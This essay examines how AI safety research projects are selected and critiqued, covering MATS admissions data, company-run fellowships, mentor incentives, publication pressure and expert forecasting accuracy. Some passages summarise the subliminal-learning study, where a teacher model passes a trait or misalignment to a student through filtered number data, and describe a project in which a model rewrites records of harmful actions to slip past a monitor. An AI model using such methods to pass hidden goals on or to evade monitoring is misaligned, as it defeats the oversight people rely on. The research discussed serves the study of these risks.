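Among applicants to the empirical track who reached the final stage, the composite predicted mentors' choices with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.68. This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. A score with no predictive value gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1. The AUC was 0.82 across everyone who had applied to the track, but that figure is inflated because mentors could hardly rank people whom the composite had already kept out of the final stage.

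Many empirical streams asked applicants to take a test of research taste, which bears more directly than the composite on whether fellows can tell which projects matter. MATS examined this test separately in *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* The test had two parts and was built around a scenario about nanobots. Applicants assessed an imaginary research direction, and graders gave each applicant a score and a label.

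| Label | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated (misused AI tools) | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Test scores had a real but modest link to whether a stream ranked an applicant. Among the 393 people who took the test, its AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69), meaning that an applicant on at least one mentor's list outscored an applicant on none about 63% of the time. The composite did about equally well on the same people, with an AUC of 0.62.

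The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03, so the test seems to measure something that a record of research and engineering doesn't. In principle, MATS should predict mentors' choices better by using both. Adding the first part of the test to the composite raised the AUC by about 0.05, although the data were also roughly compatible with no improvement.

A more basic problem with the 0.63 is that the streams had asked for the test, so mentors presumably saw the results before ranking anyone. Some of the link may exist only because they used the scores. The figure could also be too low, because everyone who took the test had already passed the central review, and any test looks weaker on a prefiltered group. The analysis instead treats the figure as too high, because the people who took the test had stronger applications on average than those who didn't. In any case,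 mentors' rankings show whom they wanted to work with, and nobody has yet shown that people who do well on the test go on to choose projects that matter.

Applicants who cheated averaged 64 points, against about 51 for everyone else, which suggests that the AI tools of early 2026 could already do this exercise about as well as the best applicants. If no one supervises the test, it may end up measuring willingness to break the rules.

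Trust also passes from person to person through references. Of the kinds of referee, people at AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with an applicant being selected. This is understandable, since mentors know how to interpret praise from someone they know, but it also favours applicants who have already worked with people in the field.

MATS kept the central review and added the research taste test to it. Applicants to the empirical track for the cohort starting in January 2027 take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they apply to streams. Mentors still make the final choice, often after interviews and tests of their own. A matching procedure then combines their rankings with the applicants' rankings of streams and gives each successful applicant a single offer.

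### A mentor who watches people work

To select fellows, Nanda instead asks applicants to his stream to spend about ten hours on an interpretability problem of their own choosing and send him what they found. MATS (2025) announced that, for summer 2026, about 32 of them would then spend five weeks in an online trial and about eight would continue to the twelve-week programme.

This gives a mentor direct evidence of how people choose problems and when they abandon them. It can also lead to different choices from the central review. Fourteen of the people in Nanda's process had failed the central scoring, and 57% of them still ended up on at least one stream's list, mostly his. The sample is small, and Nanda had already picked these people once, so this doesn't prove that the central score was wrong about them. But it shows how much a mentor's opinion of an applicant can depend on seeing them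 do research. Kidd says MATS prefers tests close to the actual research, though they are harder to run for some streams.

### Where anyone judges the project

By the time a fellow accepts an offer, advisors have rated the mentor and the mentor has ranked the fellow, but the fellow may not have a project yet. MATS (2026) explains in a guide for applicants that most fellows work out their project with their mentor in the early weeks of the program.

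Streams differ in how much say the fellow has in choosing the project. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. A mentor who works on AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to misbehave, proposes several projects and also listens to fellows' own ideas. In an agent foundations stream, mentor and fellow discuss the mentor's current research and try to settle on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies neural networks mathematically, the choice of project depends on the organisation's research goals and the fellow's preferences.

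Anthropic's stream starts with a session in which researchers pitch projects. For summer 2026, MATS expected dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere to pitch. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones.

A week's trial can't show much about whether a project's result would matter. Fellows also have a reason to prefer projects that will produce a paper. MATS tells applicants that work in this stream usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

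In one biosecurity stream for autumn 2026, fellows have wide freedom to choose a project, but the mentor must agree to it to make sure it is "both useful and viable", as MATS quotes the condition. Other mentors may well apply the same test without stating it. But when a mentor proposes a project, that mentor also judges whether it matters, and the procedure doesn't require a second opinion before work begins.

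The advisors can't fill this gap, because they rate mentors months earlier, based on projects that the mentors might supervise. The mentors of an autumn 2026 stream on scheming, in which an AI system deceives its developers while pursuing its own aims, told applicants that they didn't yet know exactly what the project would look like by September. That is reasonable in a field that changes so fast, but an advisor could have approved nothing more specific than the agenda.

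The benchmark of typos and synonyms described earlier could pass every stage of this process. Suppose four advisors give a respected robustness researcher an average of 8, since robustness matters and the researcher is good at it. The researcher becomes a mentor and picks a fellow who codes well. The fellow suggests the benchmark, and the mentor, who has several other fellows to see, agrees because the plan is clear and fits in twelve weeks. The advisors and the mentor both chose capable people. The benchmark could have been stopped only when the mentor and fellow discussed it, and the mentor didn't ask what would happen if the project succeeded.

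People outside the stream review the project if the fellow applies for six to twelve more months of funding after the main programme. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess the project milestones double-blind. In the past, these milestones have been a research plan and a poster. This is the one stage where reviewers can't credit a project for its mentor's reputation, because they don't know who the mentor is. However, MATS accepts about 80% of applicants for this extension, and by the time of the review the fellow has already spent about three months on the project.

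## Fellowships and residencies run by AI companies

Some of the people who choose and mentor MATS fellows work for AI companies, and two of those companies run their own safety fellowships. Anthropic planned to bring in its first fellows in March 2025, and OpenAI opened applications for a pilot programme in April 2026. The mentors in these programmes work for companies that build and sell the kind of system their fellows are trying to make safer.

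Google started a one-year Brain Residency in 2016, and OpenAI later offered a six-month residency, but both mainly brought people from other fields into machine learning research. Anthropic's STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships also have a purpose other than alignment research, since their participants work on what its Claude models can do.

### What the companies offer and ask for

Mentors provide most of the project ideas in Anthropic's safety programme. According to Anthropic's description of the 2026 process, they pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. Projects must be empirical and fit the company's research priorities. Potential mentors for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns.

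OpenAI listed priority areas in its call for applications, including safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. It did not specify whether fellows or mentors would propose the projects, or who would approve them. It promised that fellows would work closely with mentors but set no minimum for their meetings, whereas MATS sets a minimum of an hour a week.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program, mid-2026 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
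|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Source of projects | Mentors pitch, fellows choose | Not specified |
| Mentoring | "Direct mentorship" from Anthropic researchers | "Ongoing mentorship" |
| Access to models | Mainly open-source models and public APIs | API credits, no internal system access |
| Expected output | A public output, such as a paper submission | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
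| Support | $3,850 a week in the US, and about $15,000 a month for computing | Monthly stipend and computing |

Fellows in both programmes work largely with tools that a well-funded researcher elsewhere could also use, since an API lets outsiders send requests to a company's models. This makes their results easier for outsiders to check, but it often adds a step before the results can have an impact. If a fellow finds a weakness in an open-source model, someone inside the company has to find out whether its unreleased models share it. The mentor can do that or ask a colleague to.

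### A project from Anthropic's first cohort

*Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, lists subliminal learning among the topics of the first cohort's papers. Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, wrote *Subliminal Learning* (2025) with six co-authors, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group.

The researchers asked whether one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Developers often train models on text from other models, and they may rely on filters to remove harmful content.

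In the simplest experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list in the right format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl its favourite animal much more often than before. They also tried a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions.

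The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. The student was probably picking up patterns peculiar to the model it shared with the teacher, because a different model should also have been able to learn a hidden message about owls if the numbers had contained one. The researchers also proved, for a simplified case, that when teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

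The fellows ran the main experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model that outside customers could train on their own data, and didn't need Claude for any of the work. The paper appeared in July 2025, about four months after the cohort was due to start.

Anthropic planned for mentors to lead that cohort's projects, so a senior researcher probably had a large say in this one, though the author list can't show who first thought of the question. But Evans, the most senior co-author outside Anthropic, didn't depend on the company for his salary, so its staff weren't the only experienced people judging whether the question mattered.

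The result suggests a fairly clear threat model. A developer inspects the output of an older model that has a hidden goal, finds nothing wrong, and trains a new model on it, which passes the goal on. To prevent this, developers would have to track which model wrote their training data and avoid training a model on the output of a suspect model with the same origin. A mentor at Anthropic can find out how often the company trains models in this way, while an outside researcher would have to guess. The paper's success doesn't show whether any developer has since changed its practice.

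### What a company mentor can know and do

Company mentors are often the only people who can say who would act differently after a result. For example, a mentor who has sat through release decisions could probably say within a minute whether anyone there would look at a score from the benchmark of typos and synonyms. A university professor might supervise the same project for three months assuming that somebody would.

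Mentors inside a company can also get a result used. They can repeat an experiment on an internal model or show the result to the people who run training. Some fellows go on to do this themselves. More than 40% of Anthropic's first cohort later joined the company full-time.

Fellows at AI companies mostly don't build dangerous AI themselves. Their work therefore only weakly supports the fellowships on the broader grounds that defenders of work at AI companies sometimes give, that researchers can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* compares this to spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. The fellowships' advantage is what the mentors know, and much of that is presumably confidential. A mentor may be able to tell a fellow that a problem is worth solving without being free to explain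 why. The fellow then has to trust the mentor's judgement without learning how to reach it.

The mentor also needs colleagues who will use the results. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The teams had worked on controlling systems much more capable than today's and on preparing for their arrival. OpenAI still employs safety researchers, but a fellow working on those problems would have good reason to ask a prospective mentor which team would use the work.

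### How an employer can shape what counts as relevant

A company that asks for projects in line with its research priorities will tend to get projects that help it build and release models. Many of these are good safety projects, since a developer needs reliable monitors and evaluations. But some research would reduce risk mainly by giving the company a reason not to do something. Suppose a fellow wants to measure how much a planned design change would weaken the company's ability to monitor its models. A bad result might delay a product, and the mentor who decides whether to supervise the project may have close colleagues working on it.

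A mentor may in good faith turn down a project that asks whether anyone should build the next model. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among staff. He said they had accepted that the race between companies was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible within it. A mentor who thinks this way may judge every project by whether it would make the next model safer, and by that standard this one would look irrelevant.

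Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a similar error in his own judgement in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). For a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. Bengio spent those years mainly as a university professor, which suggests that experienced researchers anywhere can misjudge whether their own kind of work matters, even without a company salary at stake, and a company gives them further reasons to do so.

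Senior staff at AI companies can also have gaps in their knowledge. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met there had experience of keeping aeroplanes safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes a response from Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI. Achiam called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and agreed that AI hadn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. If both are right, a fellow who proposed adapting a method from aviation might struggle to find a mentor at the company who could judge it.

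Fellows may hesitate to tell a mentor that a pitched project has no path to impact. A programme that hires two in five of its fellows is partly a long job interview, whether or not the company intends it to be, and the mentor's opinion presumably counts in the hiring decision.

### What a required paper rewards

Anthropic originally gave its fellows six months and aimed for each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It now gives them four months and asks for a public output, such as a paper submission. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a listing for prospective applicants, over 80% of fellows in one early cohort produced papers.

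A deadline and a required output force a fellow to finish something and explain it, so other people can find the mistakes. "Subliminal Learning" shows that four months can be enough for a surprising result, but its question was unusually well suited to a short programme because each experiment was cheap to run and gave a clear answer.

The requirement works less well for a project whose most useful result might be a private warning to the training team, or a conclusion after six weeks that the idea won't work. A mentor who expects to be a co-author has the same incentive as the fellow to keep a publishable project going.

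OpenAI published its priorities in April 2026, ten months before its fellows are due to finish. A question could become less important in that time, so a mentor needs to be willing to drop it, even if the fellow could still write it up by February.

### Should mentors work at these companies at all?

In October 2026 Bengio went further and urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. He accepted that staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he argued that safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it lacks time and people like them.

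Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, had responded to a similar challenge a month earlier, when Coxon resigned. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, though he considered the risk from present models low. He stayed at Anthropic and maintained that it was trying its best. But he acknowledged that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't on track to find one, as Financial Express reports in *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

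Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior staff who were staying had not publicly endorsed such a warning before. Hubinger's answer counts against the simple view that company mentors can't see or admit what is wrong with their employer's plans. It is weaker evidence about the projects they approve, because a mentor can speak frankly about the danger of superintelligence and still prefer, week by week, the projects that colleagues will welcome.

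Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If he is right, the company will put too few people on the work that mentors recommend, however good the mentors' intentions. Someone who moves to an outside organisation can still mentor and has fewer reasons to favour their former employer, but their knowledge of the company's practice will go out of date, possibly within months.

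In November 2026, the writer Scott Alexander argued against a general exodus of staff from AI companies. He wants a worldwide pause in AI development but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he thinks much of the remaining hope depends on companies whose staff take alignment seriously, and that telling all such people to quit would damage that hope. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with most of this in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), arguing that people who quit and raise the alarm do draw attention to the danger. But he accepted the point about planning for a world without a pause, and called it the strongest in Alexander's essay. In that world, somebody has to know which safety methods a company could adopt, and outsiders will struggle to judge this without help from people inside.

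Staff who stay could also make it easier to act on unwelcome findings. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* imagines OpenAI's leaders ordering a switch to a model design that is harder to monitor. Organised employees could question the order or refuse to carry it out, and ask Anthropic's employees to strike if Anthropic built a model with the same design. A mentor with that support could take on a project whose result might delay a release, with some hope that the company would respond.

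## Getting senior feedback during a project, inside and outside a programme

Mentors inside and outside programmes approve a project before anyone has seen its results. At MATS, several people then look at the work again over the next ten to twelve weeks. Each later reviewer has more evidence to judge the project by, but there is less time left to change it.

### From the first meeting to the final presentation

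In the first few weeks, a mentor and fellow can still change everything except the agenda, but they don't always agree on who is responsible for doing so. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* (Raymond D, 2023) describes fellows who wavered at the start of a MATS programme because they expected direction, while their mentors expected them to find their own. Other mentors seemed to hand a finished plan to fellows who would have liked more say. The mentor and fellow should agree in their first meeting on who will check the project's path to impact, because nobody will check it if each assumes the other has.

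MATS fellows often get more than the programme's minimum of one hour a week with their mentor. Those in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported a median of two hours a week and an average of three. One had a remote mentor who, towards the end, met them for 20 to 30 minutes a week and mostly listened to updates. Another had a mentor who read their updates every day and sent ideas several times a week.

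The mentor can use these meetings to change the next experiment or end the project. But when a meeting opens with the latest graph, plans for the next graph easily fill the time. Mentor and fellow could begin every third or fourth meeting by asking whether they would choose the same project today. The fellow also has to be candid, which is harder at a distance. Raymond D, whose mentor was on another continent, notes that a remote mentor can't look into the office to see that the work has stalled.

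MATS research managers meet most fellows weekly and can pick up some of what mentors miss. MATS first tried this arrangement with Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. A staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether they needed more computing power and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent him a weekly summary. Perez said that these summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. Another mentor learned through this arrangement of doubts that they would otherwise have noticed much later, or not at all.

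None of those four questions is about whether the project matters, though at least one fellow said that their research manager pushed them to think about their theory of change. Research managers don't set the scientific direction, and 40% of the mentors who worked with one in winter 2023–24 suggested that more research experience would help. But a manager doesn't need much expertise to notice when a fellow's explanation of the project's purpose changes every week.

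Halfway through the programme, fellows write the research plan described earlier, which MATS still expected from the autumn 2026 cohort. With five or six weeks left, a fellow can change the research question if most of the code can be reused.

In winter 2023–24, the median plan scored 76 out of 100. Graders gave up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for planned activities and outputs, and the medians were 15, 32 and 32. MATS concluded that most fellows could formulate and present a plan effectively. However, the total score is too lenient a screen, because a plan with full marks for its threat model and activities but only half marks for its theory of change would score 80, above the median. A programme that wanted to stop projects with no path to impact would need a separate pass mark for the theory of change.

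Feedback at the final presentation comes too late to change the past three months' work and can only affect what the fellow does next. Researchers from outside the stream can ask a basic question that the mentor stopped asking in the second week. In winter 2023–24, the audience graded ten-minute talks, with 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why and 20 for style. The average score was 86 out of 100. Fellows now present a poster instead.

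### What fellows learn from the process

Fellows in that winter cohort rated themselves at the start and end of the programme. On ten-point scales, they reported gains of 1.35 points in research taste and 1.25 points in constructing a theory of change. On the taste scale, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they could typically find and pursue fruitful directions on their own. The average gain in taste was therefore a little under half the distance between the two. That would be a large gain for ten weeks if accurate, but there was no comparison group, and people who have just finished a demanding programme may be inclined to think it improved them.

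Mentors' ratings from later cohorts show no clear trend. According to MATS's analysis of its own data, the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in the four cohorts before summer 2026. Kidd had written in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor ratings were among the measures that had consistently increased. There may still have been improvement, since mentors may expect more each year, but the flat average doesn't support Kidd's claim.

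These ratings are also a weak measure of theories of change in particular. Mentors scored fellows on four separate qualities, but a single factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation. The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything.

Independent reviewers' scores for the research plans correlated only weakly with the mentors' ratings, and the correlation weakened over successive cohorts. The reviewers may be seeing faults that the mentors have stopped noticing, or their scores may be mostly noise. To find out, MATS could ask a third person to look at the reviewer's specific objections to plans that the mentor liked and the reviewer didn't.

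### The extension as a filter

Fellows who want to continue then apply for an extension. The extension that began in April 2024 required a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and money from an outside funder, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, supported 30 of the 42 fellows who asked it for money.

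MATS itself now pays for the extension, so fellows don't have to submit a second application. But this also means an outside funder no longer has to agree that the work is worth paying for.

MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of all fellows continue into the extension. The 80% acceptance rate covers only those who apply, so if both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply and MATS turns down roughly one fellow in five. That is a mild filter for a decision about six to twelve more months of work. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme.

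MATS still requires the mentor's endorsement, but this requirement probably removes very few people. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a fellow continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows. This is unsurprising, since the mentors had chosen these fellows and often helped shape their projects.

A high acceptance rate would be fine if nearly all the projects deserved more time. MATS's careful selection of fellows doesn't guarantee this, because a good researcher can have a project that doesn't matter. The published criteria don't include a separate decision about the project, so a reviewer who admires the fellow but doubts the work has to let one opinion override the other. MATS could instead offer some fellows an extension on condition that they change projects.

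Fellows in the 2024 extension also saw less of their mentors than before, which was part of the reason they found research managers more helpful. They described the main programme as a time for exploring and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing papers. A project approved for the extension may therefore run for most of a year before anyone senior asks again whether it is worth doing.

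### The pull towards a paper

Mentors and fellows can want different things from those months. In the same discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one MATS mentor said that a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session seemed to be fairly shallow investigations. The mentor accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but saw few projects even heading that way. The mentor argued that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from legible output, meaning work that others can easily see and judge.

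Fellows do face career pressure. In summer 2023, 75% still listed their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when the programme ended, and over 60% did the following winter. When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger résumé, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*. The survey was voluntary, and successful people were probably more likely to answer it.

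MATS adds to the pressure to publish. In its review of the 2024 extension, it recommended that staff keep encouraging fellows to aim for publications and suggested planning projects around conference deadlines. About 75% of that group published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Many said the extension was often the only part of the programme in which they produced anything legible.

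The redesigned monitor project from earlier, in which a model rewrites records of harmful actions to get them past a monitor, shows how this can spoil good work. By week seven the rewriting is slow, some of the rewritten records no longer describe the same action, and the results are hard to interpret. Meanwhile, the comparison using typos and synonyms has produced a clean graph. With a conference deadline three weeks away, the two researchers write the paper about typos and synonyms, which is much the same project their reviewers had talked them out of. Another commenter in that discussion called this "slipping off" the right problem onto an easier but useless one, and accused MATS of having done so as a programme, though they later described the criticism as low-effort and made without argument.

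The mentor who had walked around the posters tried to counter the pull by choosing, for their latest cohort, people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce something. The mentor had done this in a 2017 internship, which led to some blog posts and, they believed, a habit of thinking more deeply about AI safety. They didn't yet know how the new approach would turn out. Richard Ngo's MATS stream leaves room for this kind of work, since his only constraint is that fellows aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting.

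Such fellows are hard to supervise, because three months of careful thought and three months of drifting can look alike from outside. A written argument every two weeks would give the mentor something to criticise without committing anybody to a paper. Mentors could also reduce the pressure directly by promising at the start to write a strong reference for a fellow who shows convincingly that an idea doesn't work. Mentors already write references for fellows, and 21 former fellows in the 2025 survey credited MATS with one.

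### Researchers without a mentor

People outside a programme have to find their own critics. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi complained that the Alignment Forum offered little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. Most feedback came from asking other researchers, but newcomers usually don't know any. He thought that without feedback, they would struggle to stay motivated or keep their work relevant to the core problem.

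Shimi's remedy was Refine, a three-month incubator for five people at Conjecture, an AI alignment company. After two weeks of reading and debate, each participant was to propose an idea and discuss with him what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. They would then either develop the idea or drop it, write up what they had learned and start on another. Shimi was the only mentor at first. He wanted to be a generalist who could see merits and problems in almost any approach, partly to save the few specialists' time. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to judge at least some of the work at the end. Two people can copy this routine without a programme, but if only one of them chooses which ideas to drop, that person's blind spots will determine which ones survive.

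Shared offices make it easier to ask small questions. During the 2024 extension, 45% of fellows were based at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office used by several safety groups, and 11% at FAR Labs in Berkeley. The London office held weekly short talks, where a researcher could describe a project in a few minutes and hear the obvious objection from someone new to it. Workshops can also give feedback to people who live elsewhere. In winter 2023–24, MATS ran one on making research ideas concrete and another on theories of change.

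A forum post can reach people the author would not have thought to ask, but few may read it closely. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new research journal, wrote in April 2026 that feedback on forums was extremely uneven and that often only the most popular work received deep expert review. An author will usually do better to send a draft to a few specific people before posting it, while it is still easy to change.

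The journal is the most ambitious recent attempt to supply expert feedback. Its founders planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. On one proposed scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. A reviewer would also write a public abstract for each accepted paper, explaining its strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. The founders tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, paying reviewers a combined total of about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer follow-up questions after the conference.

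By autumn 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October. It requires a paper to be correct, insightful, and the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The last requirement comes closer than ordinary peer review to testing whether the work matters, though a paper can be valuable to researchers without lowering any risk.

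The editors reject benchmark papers without review, so they would turn away the collection of typos and synonyms. But they also reject studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. They could reject the monitor test on that ground even if a company were waiting for the result, so a rejection wouldn't show that the project was pointless. Authors must also post a preprint before they submit, so the journal's feedback comes after months of work that earlier advice might have saved. The journal does welcome negative results, so researchers who abandon an idea for a good reason have somewhere to publish what they found.

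In April 2026, The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research outside the usual journals, was considering a faster and lighter track for AI governance work. It was also asking whether to cover more technical safety research.

### A short request for advice

A researcher with no mentor can get a useful opinion from a busy stranger if the request takes five minutes to read and asks one question. It should name the threat, describe the experiment, say who would act on the result and admit which step the author trusts least. For the monitor project, it might read:

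> We want to measure how quickly an AI monitor stops catching harmful actions when another model rewrites the descriptions of them. The threat is a deployed model that disguises what it is doing. The team that runs the monitor says it would send more actions to human reviewers if detection falls too low. We are least sure that we can learn much from today's models about how later ones would evade the monitor. If the experiment works perfectly, what is the most likely reason it still wouldn't reduce the risk? We start a two-day trial on Monday and can still change or drop the project.

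The question has the adviser assume the project succeeds, so they can't spend the whole reply on sample sizes. It also asks for a reason against the project, which people find easier to give when the author has invited it. The last sentence makes clear to the adviser that their answer could still make a difference.

Three independent replies are usually enough to be useful. For this project, the researchers could ask someone who studies how models deceive their developers, someone who runs a monitor, and someone who doubts that monitoring will work on more capable systems. Three people who trained under the same mentor would be a poor choice, because they may all repeat that mentor's opinion. Editors at the Alignment Journal plan to invite at most one reviewer the author suggested. A researcher working alone can do something similar by asking the first adviser to name someone who would probably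 disagree with them.

Researchers should message each adviser separately, because in a shared document the second reader sees the first reader's comments and may simply agree with them. They also shouldn't mention that somebody well known likes the idea. The messages should be private, since the journal's founders expect public review to make the conversation less honest and more defensive.

### When advisers disagree

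If the person who runs a monitor says the project is worth doing and the sceptic says it is a waste of time, the researchers should find the step in the path to impact where the two advisers disagree. They shouldn't average the replies and conclude that the project is moderately promising.

If the advisers disagree about whether companies already run such tests, the researchers can ask a company. If they disagree about whether a model can rewrite the records without changing the harmful action, the two-day trial should settle it, and the researchers can send both advisers the result. A short call with both advisers may help once each has given an opinion separately.

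A trial can't settle a disagreement about whether better monitoring is worth having when the monitored model remains untrustworthy. Perez and Wentworth had a similar disagreement about research strategy. Asking a third senior researcher would only show which view has more support. The researchers have to decide which view of the risk they find more convincing and write down why, so that they can notice if the reason stops being true. If one adviser thinks the project could do harm, for example by publishing a working method for evading monitors, they should resolve that objection before going ahead, even if the other adviser is enthusiastic.

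### Polite and hurried replies

People in a small field have reasons to be kind to each other. One MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 asked the programme's community manager whether to be positive or realistic when discussing other fellows' projects. Senior researchers presumably face the same choice. Raymond D found that mentors differ a lot in how readily they praise, so "this is interesting" may be a strong recommendation from one mentor and a way of ending the conversation from another.

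A polite reply often contains nothing that could change the plan. The adviser likes the direction, suggests another paper to read and asks to see the results. An adviser in a hurry tends to comment on whatever came first in the message, or to recommend a favourite method without explaining how it would help. An adviser who has thought about the project will usually mention a detail specific to it, such as what the monitoring team would do with a borderline score.

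If an adviser gives a vague yes, the researchers can test it by asking, for example, whether the adviser would put one of their own fellows on the project for three months, or what they would have that fellow do instead. A merely polite answer is harder to give because the adviser has to compare the project with something they want done. If the adviser still gives no reason, the researchers should treat the reply as uninformative and shouldn't tell the next person that a senior researcher has approved the project.

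## How accurate senior judgement is, and how to test it

A senior researcher can give a frank, well-reasoned opinion and still be wrong. Nobody has measured how often alignment mentors misjudge which projects matter, so the numbers in the first example are invented.

### What a fairly good mentor is worth

If a mentor reads 100 proposals, of which 20 matter, and judges each kind correctly 70% of the time, they will approve 14 of the 20 that matter and 24 of the 80 that don't. About 37% of the 38 approved proposals matter, compared with 20% of the original 100. The mentor also rejects six proposals that matter.

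The mentor's approval raises the chance that a project matters from one in five to a little over one in three. For a programme with room for 38 projects, this is a large improvement. Choosing 38 at random would give it about eight that matter, while the mentor finds 14 for the same stipends and computing. But the other 24 fellows still spend months on projects that don't matter, and each can truthfully say that a senior researcher approved the work.

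The programme would have to run all 62 rejected proposals to find the six good ones. That is about ten projects for each good one, compared with fewer than three among the approved proposals, so a programme with few places is right not to run them. The loss is more serious if a few projects matter far more than the rest. If one of the 20 good projects would do more good than the other 19 combined, there is a 30% chance that the mentor rejects it.

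Good proposals may also be rarer than one in five. If only five in 100 matter, the same mentor approves 32, and only three or four of those matter.

A single accuracy figure combines false acceptances and false rejections, so it can be misleading. A mentor who rejected all 100 proposals would be right about 80 of them, ten more than the mentor in the example, but would leave the programme with no projects. A useful test therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately.

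### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) directly measures expert judgement on a narrower question, which of two competing research ideas worked better. The ideas in each pair, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, came from the same conference paper, which reported results for both on at least three benchmarks. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as better.

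Wen's team tested how well people could do this on 45 pairs of ideas from research on language processing. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five experts worked on each topic, 25 in all, and 68% of them had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The team discarded three answers from people who had already read about both ideas.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
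|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts on each topic | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| The team's AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than guessing, which would get about half of the pairs right. The 60.0% for the best expert on each topic is no evidence that any of the experts could do the task, because the team picked those experts by their scores on these same pairs. With about nine pairs to a topic, the best of five people guessing at random would score roughly 69% on average.

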